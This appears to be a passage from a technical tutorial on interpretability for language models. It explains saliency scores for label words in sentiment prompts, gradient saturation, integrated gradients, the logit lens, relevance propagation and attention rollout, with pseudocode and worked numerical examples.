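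If the labels come after the review, the experimenter should group the links to the label words by whether they start in the review or in the instruction. Only the links from the review resemble the original $S_{wp}$.

Yuan and colleagues regrouped the links similarly for another kind of zero-shot prompt. They followed each question with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. They measured the flow from the question to the phrase, from the question to the reasoning, and from the phrase to the reasoning. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Qwen-14B's average scores for all three flows were higher when its answer was correct. When the reasoning succeeded, the flow from question to phrase peaked in the early layers.

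This shows that the calculation does not need solved examples, but the result does not apply to sentiment labels. The phrase comes after the question and can draw information from it, whereas the labels in the running prompt come first. The comparison is also correlational, so easier questions could produce both the higher scores and the more correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues also differed in how they chose the output to explain. They found that the answer did not always appear at the last step, so they located it with search patterns and took the gradient there. This search is unnecessary for the running prompt as long as the model answers directly after the colon.

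### The procedure

The following pseudocode computes the scores for a set of reviews. $F$ stands for either the loss or the logit difference.

```
for each review x:
    tokens, label_positions, q = build_prompt(x)
    logits, A = run_model(tokens)         # A[l][h]: attention table
    F = output_quantity(logits[q])        # read at the target only
    G = gradient of F with respect to every A[l][h]

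    for each layer l:
        I = 0
        for each head h:
            product = A[l][h] * G[l][h]   # element by element
            save product[q, :]            # keep the signs
            I = I + abs(product)

        S_pq[x, l]  = mean of I[q, p]  over label positions p
        S_wp[x, l]  = mean of I[p, j]  over label positions p, j < p
        S_ww[x, l]  = mean of I[i, j]  over the other pairs j < i
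        share[x, l] = sum of I[q, p] over p / sum of I[q, j] over j <= q

average each score over the reviews
```

One backward pass is enough because every gradient is taken of the same output at $q$. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, needed a separate backward pass for every token because they were studying how each step of a model's written reasoning depended on earlier steps. They also divided each row of saliencies by its sum. Dividing the row for $q$ in the same way and adding up the label tokens' entries gives the final-row share.

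The loss must come from the target position alone. Many libraries average a language model's loss over all tokens of the prompt, and the gradients of that average would reflect how well the model predicts the instruction and the review. Averaging the loss over a batch also divides each review's gradient by the batch size, which summing $F$ over the batch avoids. If the prompts in a batch have different lengths, padding may also shift the label positions.

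### Getting the attention table and its gradient

FlashAttention and similar kernels process attention in small blocks and never store the full table of weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `attn_implementation="eager"` selects a slower version that builds the table, and `output_attentions=True` returns it. The experimenter should run a few prompts with both versions and check that the logits agree up to rounding error.

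To get a usable gradient, the returned table must be the same object that the model multiplies by the value vectors. If it is a separate copy, the output does not depend on it, and the software reports no gradient. The gradient can also be missing if all the model's parameters are frozen, because the software then does not record the computation. Turning on gradients for the input embeddings fixes this second problem.

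Michel and colleagues' mask variables are a convenient alternative. Multiplying each attention table by a mask of ones, just before the model applies the table to the value vectors, leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to each mask entry is already the product $A\,\partial F/\partial A$. The identity between links and heads provides a good test of the code, because the signed products in each head's row for $q$ should add up to $o_q\cdot g_q$.

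The memory needed to store attention weights grows with the square of the prompt length. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so a prompt of 40 tokens produces about 1.9 million attention weights, which take up less than 8 megabytes at four bytes each. At 1,000 tokens, the weights take up 4.8 gigabytes, and their gradients take up the same amount. SST-2 prompts are short, so the model's parameters take up most of the memory. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a guide to a software library for attribution, describes running a related gradient method on GPT2-XL with a 6-gigabyte graphics card by loading the parameters in 8-bit form. That method multiplies gradients by layer activations instead of attention weights, so the example does not include the memory needed to store the attention weights.

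### Rounding and absolute values

Low-precision numbers can distort small gradients. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent positive numbers below about $6\times10^{-8}$. For a review with $\Delta=12$, the loss gradient is about $6\times10^{-6}$ times the gradient of $\Delta$ in magnitude. If raising an attention weight by one unit would change $\Delta$ by 0.001, the loss gradient is about $6\times10^{-9}$, which rounds to zero. The label words would then appear to have no influence because of rounding.

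Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much wider range but has fewer significant digits. It has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a probability of 0.999 is rounded to 1 and its loss gradient becomes zero. Logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125, which can noticeably change a small logit difference. Computing the final softmax and the loss in 32-bit precision removes part of the problem. With only 1,000 short reviews, running the whole model in 32-bit precision is usually practical, as is at least recomputing a sample that way and comparing the scores.

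Taking absolute values before or after adding across heads changes what the score measures. Suppose one head's product for the link from "positive" to the target is +0.05 and another's is −0.04. Taking absolute values first gives 0.09, the heads' total use of the link, while adding first gives 0.01, the link's net effect in that layer. Wang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all take absolute values first, so scores computed in the other order are not comparable with theirs.

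Xu and colleagues took absolute values so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel when they combined tokens into steps. They acknowledge that signed scores could reveal where the model suppresses information. Signs are particularly useful for sentiment because they separate heads where the label words push the answer towards "positive" from heads where they push it towards "negative". Saving the signed products for the row at $q$ allows both signed and absolute scores to be computed.

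Large positive and negative contributions can also cancel when averaged across reviews. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to prevent such cancellation by taking the absolute value for each input before averaging. In a balanced sentiment dataset, a link that raises $\Delta$ for good reviews and lowers it for bad ones could strongly affect every answer and still have a signed average near zero.

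Whether one adds or averages over heads matters less. Wang and colleagues add them in their formula but describe an average in their text. In GPT2-XL the sum is 25 times the average in every layer, so the choice doesn't change the shape of the curves, but it does affect comparisons between models with different numbers of heads.

### The first application to label words

Wang and colleagues first used these scores on few-shot prompts with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). Their datasets were SST-2 for sentiment, TREC for question types, AGNews for news topics and EmoC for emotions in dialogue. Each prompt contained one demonstration per class in random order. They evaluated 1,000 test examples from each dataset and averaged over five random seeds.

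On all four datasets, $S_{wp}$ was the largest of the three scores in the early layers and $S_{pq}$ was small. In the later layers, $S_{pq}$ became the largest. Both were usually above $S_{ww}$. The pattern was similar with two demonstrations per class. Wang and colleagues proposed that label words gather information from the demonstrations in early layers and that the model uses the label words to produce its answer in later layers. They then tested this idea by blocking attention and by correlating attention with the model's answers.

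The curves show the relative sizes of the three scores within each layer, so the $S_{pq}$ curve can rise even when the score itself does not. The model was also weak by current standards. With one demonstration per class, it reached 61.3% accuracy on SST-2, where guessing would give about 50%. The SST-2 curve therefore includes many reviews that the model got wrong.

Part of the pattern follows from the architecture. The answer depends only on the final state at $q$, so attention at other positions in the last layer cannot affect it. Every link into a label word in that layer therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, which makes $S_{wp}$ zero there whatever the model has learned. $S_{pq}$ will exceed $S_{wp}$ by the last layer as long as the target uses the label words at all. The informative parts of the curves are how early this happens and how large $S_{pq}$ is compared with other links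 into the target.

$S_{ww}$ is a poor basis for that last comparison. The SST-2 prompts had about 18 tokens of demonstrations and 19 tokens of new text, which makes 666 possible links between different tokens. If the label words are the 9th and 18th tokens, 25 links lead into them and two lead from them to the target, leaving 639 for $S_{ww}$. In the last layer, only the 34 of those links that end at the target can have a saliency above zero. The zeros lower the average by a factor of about 19, so $S_{pq}$ would exceed $S_{ww}$ even if each label word mattered only a tenth as much to the target as the average other token. The final-row share avoids this problem because it compares the label tokens only with other tokens linked to the target position in the same layer.

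## Saturation: vanishing gradients and answers already settled

"Saturation" has two meanings in research on language models, and both affect how to read a saliency score. Gradient saturation is the shrinking of gradients when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, which can make an influential label word look unimportant. Layer saturation is the point after which the model's leading answer no longer changes from layer to layer. Neither measures label-word influence, and a review can show one without the other. For example, "positive" may take a lasting lead halfway through the layers and still end with a probability of only 60%, or it may take the lead only in the last layer and end at 99.9%.

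### Why gradients vanish when the model is confident

Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the loss covers only the two labels, so that $\mathcal{L}=\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Its derivative with respect to the logit difference is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta}=-\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=-\bigl(1-P(\text{correct})\bigr)$$

The size of this derivative multiplies every loss-based saliency score for the review. It approaches zero as the model becomes more certain, no matter how much a link contributes to $\Delta$. Tripling every contribution in the earlier one-head example shows how quickly this happens. The attention weights stay the same, but each unit of attention has three times the effect on the logit difference.

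| Quantity | Original example | Tripled example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| Contribution of the link from "positive" to $\Delta$ | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saliency of that link, from the loss | 0.109 | 0.0036 |
| Actual rise in loss if the link is removed | 0.192 | 0.035 |

The last row again keeps the other attention weights fixed. Part of the fall in saliency reflects a real drop in how much the loss depends on the label word, because the review alone contributes 4.5 to the logit difference in the tripled example, enough for a confident answer. But the actual effect shrinks by a factor of about 5, while the saliency shrinks by a factor of 30. The saliency therefore falls from about 57% of the actual effect to about 10%.

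*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) observed the same problem in an LSTM, an older type of language model, using 20 passages in which the model predicted the next word from the ten words before it. The gradients were tiny compared with the prediction scores and similar in size for several words. In one passage, the model predicted "than", and the gradient gave the preceding word "more" a slightly negative score.

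With the full loss, gradients can stay large even when the choice between the labels is clear, because words outside the list still compete with the labels for probability.

A more accurate model usually classifies more reviews confidently. Those reviews add little to a loss-based average, so the average can reflect a small and unusual part of the dataset. With the two-label loss, the final-row share avoids this problem because the common factor cancels, leaving the share at 52% in both versions of the example. Averaging shares therefore gives confidently classified reviews the same weight as uncertain ones, but it discards the size of the effect.

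### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to take gradients of the logit difference $\Delta$, which requires no extra computation. The score for "positive" is then 1.2 in the original example and 3.6 in the tripled one. This score measures how much the link adds to the model's preference, even when the preference is already so strong that removing the link would barely change the probability. However, it removes only the saturation caused by the final softmax and logarithm. The model also normalizes its final state, dividing it by its overall size, so an added contribution has less effect when the state is already large, and the gradient of $\Delta$ can still understate a link's role.

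The other remedy is to integrate gradients while scaling attention up from zero. *Self-Attention Attribution* defines the score for head $h$ in one layer as

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights of all heads in the layer, $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $F$ is the output to explain. Attention in that layer passes no information between tokens at $\alpha=0$ and has its normal strength at $\alpha=1$. The integral therefore includes gradients from points where the answer is not yet settled, as well as from the nearly flat region near $\alpha=1$.

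In the one-head example, scaling attention by $\alpha$ scales the logit difference by the same amount. If $c$ is a link's contribution to $\Delta$ and $F$ is the probability of "positive", the integral is

$$\int_0^1 c\,P(\alpha\Delta)\bigl(1-P(\alpha\Delta)\bigr)\,d\alpha=\frac{c}{\Delta}\bigl(P(\Delta)-P(0)\bigr)$$

where $P(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The score for "positive" is

$$\frac{1.2}{2.3}(0.909-0.5)=0.213$$

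in the original example and

$$\frac{3.6}{6.9}(0.999-0.5)=0.260$$

in the tripled one. So the integrated score increases slightly where the ordinary saliency almost disappears.

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all links add up to the difference between the output at full attention and the output at the starting point. In the original example, the scores are 0.213 for "positive", −0.071 for "negative" and 0.267 for the review. They add up to 0.409, the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.909.

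Removing the link lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.159 in the original example but by only 0.035 in the tripled one, even though the integrated score is higher in the tripled one. The integrated score is therefore not a better estimate of the effect of removing the link. The two differ because the integrated score is the link's share of the whole increase from 0.5, while the removal effect is how much the probability falls when every other link remains.

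The evidence that integrated attention scores identify important parts of a model comes mainly from BERT fine-tuned on classification tasks, including SST-2. *Self-Attention Attribution* reports that removing only the two highest-scoring of the 12 heads in each layer sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the heads with the highest average attention had a weaker effect. The inputs contained no instruction or list of labels, so these experiments do not test links from label words. For few-shot prompts, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reports that integrated gradients reliably capture the influence of individual solved examples. This finding concerns whole examples, and the label word is only one part of each.

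### Baseline, steps and cost

The integral's starting point, or baseline, should represent the absence of the influence being studied. In the one-head example, zero attention gives both labels a probability of 0.5. In a real model, setting one layer's attention to zero leaves the other layers running, and *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that such a baseline is not a consistent neutral state. The residual paths that carry each token's state past the attention step also remain active, and parallel heads may too, depending on what the experimenter scales. The resulting offsets can make the scores harder to interpret.

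Suppose the other layers in the original example already add 4 to the logit difference. The probability of "positive" is then 0.982 at zero attention and 0.998 at full attention. The scores for this layer's links therefore sum to only 0.016, and the score for "positive" falls from 0.213 to 0.008. Integration does not avoid the saturation here because the model is never undecided along the path. If the experimenter uses the logit difference as $F$ instead, the score for "positive" stays at 1.2.

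Scaling attention in all layers together gives a more uniform baseline. At $\alpha=0$, the target position receives nothing from other tokens, so the prediction depends only on the final colon and is the same for every review. Alternatively, we can scale only the links from the label tokens. The scores then add up to the effect of removing just those links, and the integral divides this effect among the labels, heads and layers.

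All these paths pass through unusual states. Attention weights normally sum to one, but at $\alpha=0.1$ they sum to 0.1, which never happens in training. In the tripled example, about 60% of the integrated score comes from $\alpha<0.2$. A large score may therefore mostly reflect how the model behaves when its attention is far weaker than normal.

Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a number of points. *Self-Attention Attribution* used 20 equal steps and took the gradient at the end of each:

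$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}_h(A)=\frac{A_h}{m}\odot\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h},\qquad m=20$$

This method gives "positive" a score of 0.208 instead of 0.213 in the original example, and 0.238 instead of 0.260 in the tripled one. The error is larger in the tripled example because the gradient is largest near zero attention, which the sum leaves out. Taking gradients at the middle of each step, with $\alpha=0.025, 0.075$ and so on, gives 0.213 and 0.260 with the same number of calculations. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output. If they do not, the experimenter needs more steps or has an error in the code.

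*Self-Attention Attribution* took about one second on an Nvidia V100 graphics card for a 128-token input to the 12-layer BERT-base. For GPT2-XL, 20 steps in each of 48 layers would require 960 gradient calculations per review, versus one for the ordinary score. Scaling all layers together reduces this to 20. For most sentiment experiments, it is reasonable to compute the logit-difference gradient for every review, then use integration on a smaller sample to check whether the ranking of links changes.

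### Reading an answer at every layer

None of these remedies determines at what depth the model reaches its answer. The usual tool for that is the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. For the state $x_q^l$ at the target position after layer $l$, it computes

$$z^l=E\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_q^l),\qquad \Delta_l=z^l_{\text{positive}}-z^l_{\text{negative}}$$

$E$ is the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the final normalization step. The calculation requires no training or gradients. At the last layer, it returns the model's actual logit difference.

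Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this kind of readout to look for saturation events, in which a feed-forward network moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In 2,000 examples from Wikipedia text, they analysed 1,579 events before the last layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 and 1,184 in a 16-layer model. They also trained a rule to detect these events and stop the smaller model early. It preserved the final prediction in 94.1% of cases and reduced computation by 20% on average. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports stronger saturation events across various tasks and models when the readout uses the state after the residual connection.

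Layers after a saturation event can still change the ranking below the top token. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL and found that the most likely token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. If "positive" ranks first and "negative" second, the later layers may still be determining the position of "negative", which changes $\Delta$ without changing the answer.

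The second-ranked token also seems more meaningful when it settles early. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct in 32.0% of cases if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17.1% if the last layer determined it. These figures come from predicting ordinary text, not from choosing between listed labels.

Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the sequence as a series of separate tasks, in which the model moves to the next token once it has fixed the previous one. As evidence, they copied states between positions in the same text that had the same final prediction but settled at different depths. In one example, both positions predicted "artist", one from layer 25 and the other from layer 40. Inserting the state from the earlier-settling position made the other position settle at layer 26. Across 200 pairs, states from the saturation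 layer or later often had this effect, and earlier states almost never did. This is partly expected, because states from the saturation layer or later already ranked the shared answer first.

Tokens also tended to settle in order, up to the fourth, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. The architecture can therefore produce this order without any learned decision process.

### Limits of the logit lens

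Intermediate states may represent information in a form that the output matrix cannot read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate linear transformation with an added constant for each layer, so that the readout matches the final output as closely as possible. This makes information visible at earlier layers, but the transformation may do some of the conversion that the model itself performs only in later layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues warn that it could also hide changes among lower-ranked tokens. If an answer settles at different layers under the two lenses, the range between those layers is more informative than either layer alone.

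With only two labels, if the lens is biased towards "positive" at every layer regardless of the review, all reviews that end in "positive" will appear to have settled at layer 1. Subtracting each layer's average $\Delta_l$ over a balanced set of reviews removes this bias. The settling layer is then the first layer from which the corrected $\Delta_l$ keeps its final sign. Reviews whose final answer changes under the correction need a separate analysis.

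Li and colleagues applied a layer-by-layer readout to a zero-shot prompt that names its labels. They suspected that with a poor label set, a model might reach its answer only in the last layers. On a dataset of social media posts, they compared two label sets for Flan-T5-xl, one with "comment" and one that replaced it with "neutral" and performed better. With the better set, the correct label tended to move towards first place earlier. This is a single example, and the model's general tendency to produce each of the two words could also explain the gap.

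### Plotting the score against the settling layer

An average curve of $S_{pq}$ by layer cannot show whether label-word influence coincides with the answer settling, because different reviews settle at different depths. A heat map of individual reviews can:

1. Compute $S_{pq}$ from the logit difference for every review and layer. Divide each review's scores by their largest value.
2. Use the logit lens to find each review's settling layer.
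3. Give each review a row and each layer a column, and let the colour show the score. Sort the rows by settling layer and mark that layer in each row.
4. Calculate the correlation across reviews between the settling layer and the layer with the highest score.

If the bright band follows the marked layers, the model draws on the label words later for reviews whose answers settle later. If the band stays in the same columns while the marked layers shift, the score probably reflects what those layers generally do rather than when each answer settles. Attention in layer $l$ happens before the readout after layer $l$, so attention in the settling layer can itself help settle the answer.

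*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) made a simpler comparison in few-shot prompts, using saliency at layer 14 to represent the middle layers, where accuracy rises sharply. The highest scores were on links from the answers of the solved examples to the last position of the new question. This fits the idea that the model gathers information from the examples there, but measuring a single layer cannot show whether the score peaks at that depth.

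The highest score may come before the settling layer because the model needs further steps to turn what it has read into an answer. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) found such a delay in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Over 500 examples, attention from text to image had collapsed by layer 18, but the main shift towards the final prediction came around layer 22. The same delay could occur in a sentiment prompt, although image tokens are very different from label words and attention is not saliency. Attention might carry information from "positive" to the target position in one layer, and feed-forward networks might raise the word's logit several layers later.

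A score that peaks after the settling layer can just mean that the label words strengthen an answer already in the lead. Suppose $\Delta_{20}=3$, a label link in layer 30 adds 2, and nothing else changes. The link has a high score, but the model would still answer "positive" without it. Geva and colleagues found related behaviour in the last feed-forward layers, where some large updates promote unlikely words and leave the leading tokens in place.

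A late link can still be necessary. If layer 40 in the same example subtracts 4, the final difference is $3+2-4=1$. "Positive" leads from layer 20 onwards, so the answer appears to have settled before the label link acts. Without that link, the final difference would be −1, and the model would answer "negative". The score and the settling layer are the same in both examples, so distinguishing them requires a run with the link removed.

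## Other scores for the same dependence

Several methods estimate, without changing the model's computation, how much an answer depends on the label words. One multiplies an attention weight by its gradient. Some others measure a single attention link, while others trace a word's influence through every layer. Their scores for the same label word can therefore differ even when all are calculated correctly.

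### Attention and the size of what it passes on

The simplest alternative is the raw attention weight $A(q,p)$ that the target position $q$ gives to a label token at position $p$. It requires one forward pass and no gradient. It shows where a head looks, but not how much the head takes from there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that the head passes on:

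$$N(q,p)=\lVert A(q,p)\,f(x_p)\rVert,\qquad f(x_p)=v_p W^O$$

Here $x_p$ is the state at the label token, $v_p$ is its value vector, and $W^O$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into an update of the residual stream. The score still takes only one forward pass.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this score to BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. BERT's heads gave large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but the token contributed little to their output because its vectors were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Raw attention therefore overstates the contribution of punctuation in particular. If the same holds in decoder models, raw attention would understate the importance of a label word such as "positive" relative to the colons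 and commas in the prompt.

The correction does not help compare reviews when the labels come before the review. The state at "positive" is then the same for every review, so within one head $N(q,p)$ is the attention weight times a constant. The correction can still change how "positive" ranks against a comma, but the order of reviews by their score for "positive" stays the same.

Vector length also doesn't capture direction. A head may copy a long vector from "positive" that raises the logits of both labels equally, or affects neither. $N(q,p)$ has the same value whether we want to explain the logit difference, the loss or the probability of "neutral". The saliency score does depend on which output we want to explain, because it uses the gradient of that output.

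### Direct and indirect paths

Information from a label word can also reach the target position through other tokens. Suppose that in layer 1, the word "Sentiment" at the end of the running prompt attends to "positive" with weight 0.4. In layer 2, the target position attends to "Sentiment" with weight 0.5 and to "positive" with weight 0.1. Each unit of information from "positive" that reaches the target adds 4 to the logit difference $\Delta$.

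| Path | Contribution to $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| "positive" → target | $0.1\times4=0.4$ |
| "positive" → "Sentiment" → target | $0.4\times0.5\times4=0.8$ |
| Total | 1.2 |

The label-to-target score includes only the 0.4. The full saliency table also contains the other 0.8, but it appears twice, once on the link from "positive" to "Sentiment" and once on the link from "Sentiment" to the target, so adding up all the links would give 2.0, which is too high.

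An input-level score measures how the output depends on the vector that enters the model at "positive". In this example it gives the correct total of 1.2, but it would also give 1.2 if all the influence were direct. If the indirect path contributed −0.4 instead of 0.8, it would cancel the direct path and the score would be zero, even though the model uses the label word in two ways.

By the later layers, the state at "positive" includes information from earlier words of the instruction. The label-to-target score counts everything that passes through that position, while an input-level score counts only what comes from the word itself. This difference could be large in few-shot prompts, because a label word's state may carry information from a whole solved example.

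An experimenter can separate direct from indirect influence by computing the input-level gradient twice, without altering the model's forward pass. The second computation blocks gradients through the states of all tokens except the label tokens and the target. Its result covers the direct paths and any paths from one label to the other, and the difference between the two results covers the remaining paths.

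### Gradients on the input words

Let $e_p$ be the embedding of a label token, which is the vector that enters the first layer, and let $F$ be the output to explain. Three scores are common:

| Score | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\left\lVert\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial e_p}\right\rVert_1$ | One backward pass |
| Input × gradient | $e_p\cdot\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial e_p}$ | One backward pass |
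| Integrated gradients | $(e_p-e'_p)\cdot\displaystyle\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(e'+\alpha(e-e'))}{\partial e_p}\,d\alpha$ | One backward pass per step |

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. It has no sign, so it cannot show which label the word favours. Input × gradient estimates the effect of setting the vector to zero. Integrated gradients work like the integrated attention score, except that the path runs from baseline embeddings $e'$ to the real prompt's embeddings.

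None of these scores needs the attention table, so they can be computed with FlashAttention. The gradient must be taken at the label's position in the prompt, because the gradient of the word's row in the embedding matrix also includes other occurrences of the word and, in models that use one matrix for both input and output, the word's role as an answer.

The choice of baseline affects the result. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, teaching material on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens and mask tokens among the options. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that points on a straight line between a baseline and a word do not represent real text. Their method uses intermediate points close to actual words. They report better explanations than standard integrated gradients gives on several sentiment datasets.

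A baseline that blanks out the entire prompt is a poor choice for label words because it also removes the instruction and the review. The experimenter can instead replace only the labels with neutral words of the same token length. If $\Delta$ is 2.3 with "positive or negative" and 1.8 with the replacements, the label tokens' scores must add up to 0.5 by completeness. This total measures the effect of naming these particular labels, although it depends on the neutral words chosen.

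### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output, such as $\Delta$, and distributes it backwards through the network. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. Ideally, the relevances in every layer add up to the original output, although constant terms can absorb some of it. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to attention. A head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the two. The attention link from the target to a label token receives

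$$R_{A(q,p)}=\sum_k\frac{A(q,p)\,v_{p,k}}{2\,o_{q,k}+\varepsilon}\,R_{o_{q,k}}$$

where $k$ runs over the entries of the head's output $o_q$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An equal share goes to the value vector.

This is closely related to the saliency score. If the relevance of each output entry equals that entry times its gradient, the formula reduces to half of the signed product $A(q,p)\,\partial F/\partial A(q,p)$. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP can be implemented as input × gradient with modified gradients. For a single link, the two scores therefore differ mainly in how the signal travels back through the later layers. For example, adding to a state also changes the divisor in the next normalization layer, which can offset much of the contribution.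 An ordinary gradient includes this effect, whereas AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through the normalization unchanged.

CP-LRP, an earlier variant, treats attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. In the one-head example with $\Delta=2.3$, it assigns +1.2 to "positive", −0.4 to "negative" and +1.5 to the review. These scores can mislead when the labels precede the review, because the review can then affect a label word's contribution only by changing the attention weight. CP-LRP still assigns the whole contribution to "positive", even if the head attended to that word because the review was favourable. AttnLRP passes half of the relevance back through the attention weights, and some of that half can reach the review.

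The exact shares are partly a matter of convention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2\times3\times4$. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP's rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with the last two, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the result by 24 in both cases.

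AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for each token, so a 40-token prompt needs about 40 passes.

### Tracing a path through the layers

Attention rollout combines the attention tables of successive layers by matrix multiplication:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)}$$

Rollout starts with the identity matrix and usually averages over heads first. In the two-layer example, it gives "positive" a score of $0.1+0.4\times0.5=0.3$ if the state at "positive" stays the same in layer 1. The score therefore includes the indirect path. But it would still be 0.3 if the information from "positive" had no effect on the answer, because rollout leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks.

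Rollout has a further problem in decoder models. The first token can attend only to itself, so rollout never moves weight away from it. If every later token gives the first one 10% of its attention in each layer, the first token ends up with $1-0.9^{48}$, or 99.4%, of the total weight in a 48-layer model. The label words share the remaining 0.6% with all the other tokens, however much they affect the answer.

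Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace paths with the vectors that the model actually adds. They start from the final state at the target position and work backwards. Each state $y$ is a sum of vectors $z_j$ from attention links, a feed-forward network or the residual path. The importance of each vector depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\bigl(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\,0\bigr)$$

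$$\text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\text{proximity}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k\text{proximity}(z_k,y)}$$

The algorithm keeps links above a threshold (0.04 in one example with GPT2-small) and repeats the procedure from the states they lead to. The resulting graph could show, for instance, a route from "positive" through "Sentiment" to the colon. Ferrando and Voita's method needs only one forward pass. For 50 prompts in which GPT2-small had to choose the right name, it took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated search based on activation patching.

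This formula handles opposing label words poorly. If each vector in the one-head example is a single number, with 1.2 from "positive", −0.4 from "negative" and 1.5 from the review, the sum is 2.3 and the proximities are 1.2, 0 and 1.5. "Positive" then has an importance of 44% and the review 56%, while "negative" disappears from the graph even though removing it would raise $\Delta$ by 0.4. Real vectors have many dimensions and will rarely cancel this neatly, but the formula still gives more importance to whichever label agrees with the result.

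The graph explains the final state as a whole, not the choice between two labels, so it also includes heads that the model uses for almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used flow routes alongside a form of patching, likewise notes that flow routes tend to find more generic components and larger circuits. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a comparison prompt, these generic heads no longer appeared.

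The comparison prompt has to suit the question. In one task, GPT2-small had to complete a date range with a later year. Starting the comparison range in a year ending in "01" left the important heads almost unchanged, because the model still had to pick a larger number, whereas a year ending in "00" made them less important. For sentiment, comparing a favourable review with an unfavourable one would isolate what separates the two answers, and comparing the running prompt with an open prompt would isolate what the list of labels adds.

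ALTI-Logit, a related method, splits the answer's logit among tokens and feed-forward networks. Arras and colleagues point out that it does not trace the feed-forward networks' share any further back. If a feed-forward network at the target uses information from "positive" to raise the logit, ALTI-Logit attributes the increase to the network rather than to the label word.

### Which scores hold up

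Two studies compared several of these scores on film reviews. Achtibat and colleagues removed words from IMDB reviews, starting either with the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves for LLaMA 2-7b. You and colleagues masked one word at a time in SST sentences and correlated the change in a fine-tuned BERT's output with each score. Higher values are better in both columns:

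| Score | LLaMA 2-7b on IMDB, area | BERT on SST, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 0.22 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | −0.05 |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | not tested |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | 0.08 |

Both studies give good reason to avoid rollout. Their results differ on the two forms of relevance propagation, partly because they use different measures. When You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79). Developers' own tests are also weak evidence, since CP-LRP and AttnLRP each did best in the paper that introduced it. Neither study tested words that name the possible answers.

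In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested input-level scores on few-shot prompts with a known correct explanation. Most of the solved examples fitted two rules. Turning "aa" into "aaaa", for instance, could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. A single decisive example ruled out one of the rules, as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" rules out doubling. A good score should rank that example highly. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on five tasks of this kind and one simple recall task, each with 360 questions. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and kept only correct answers.

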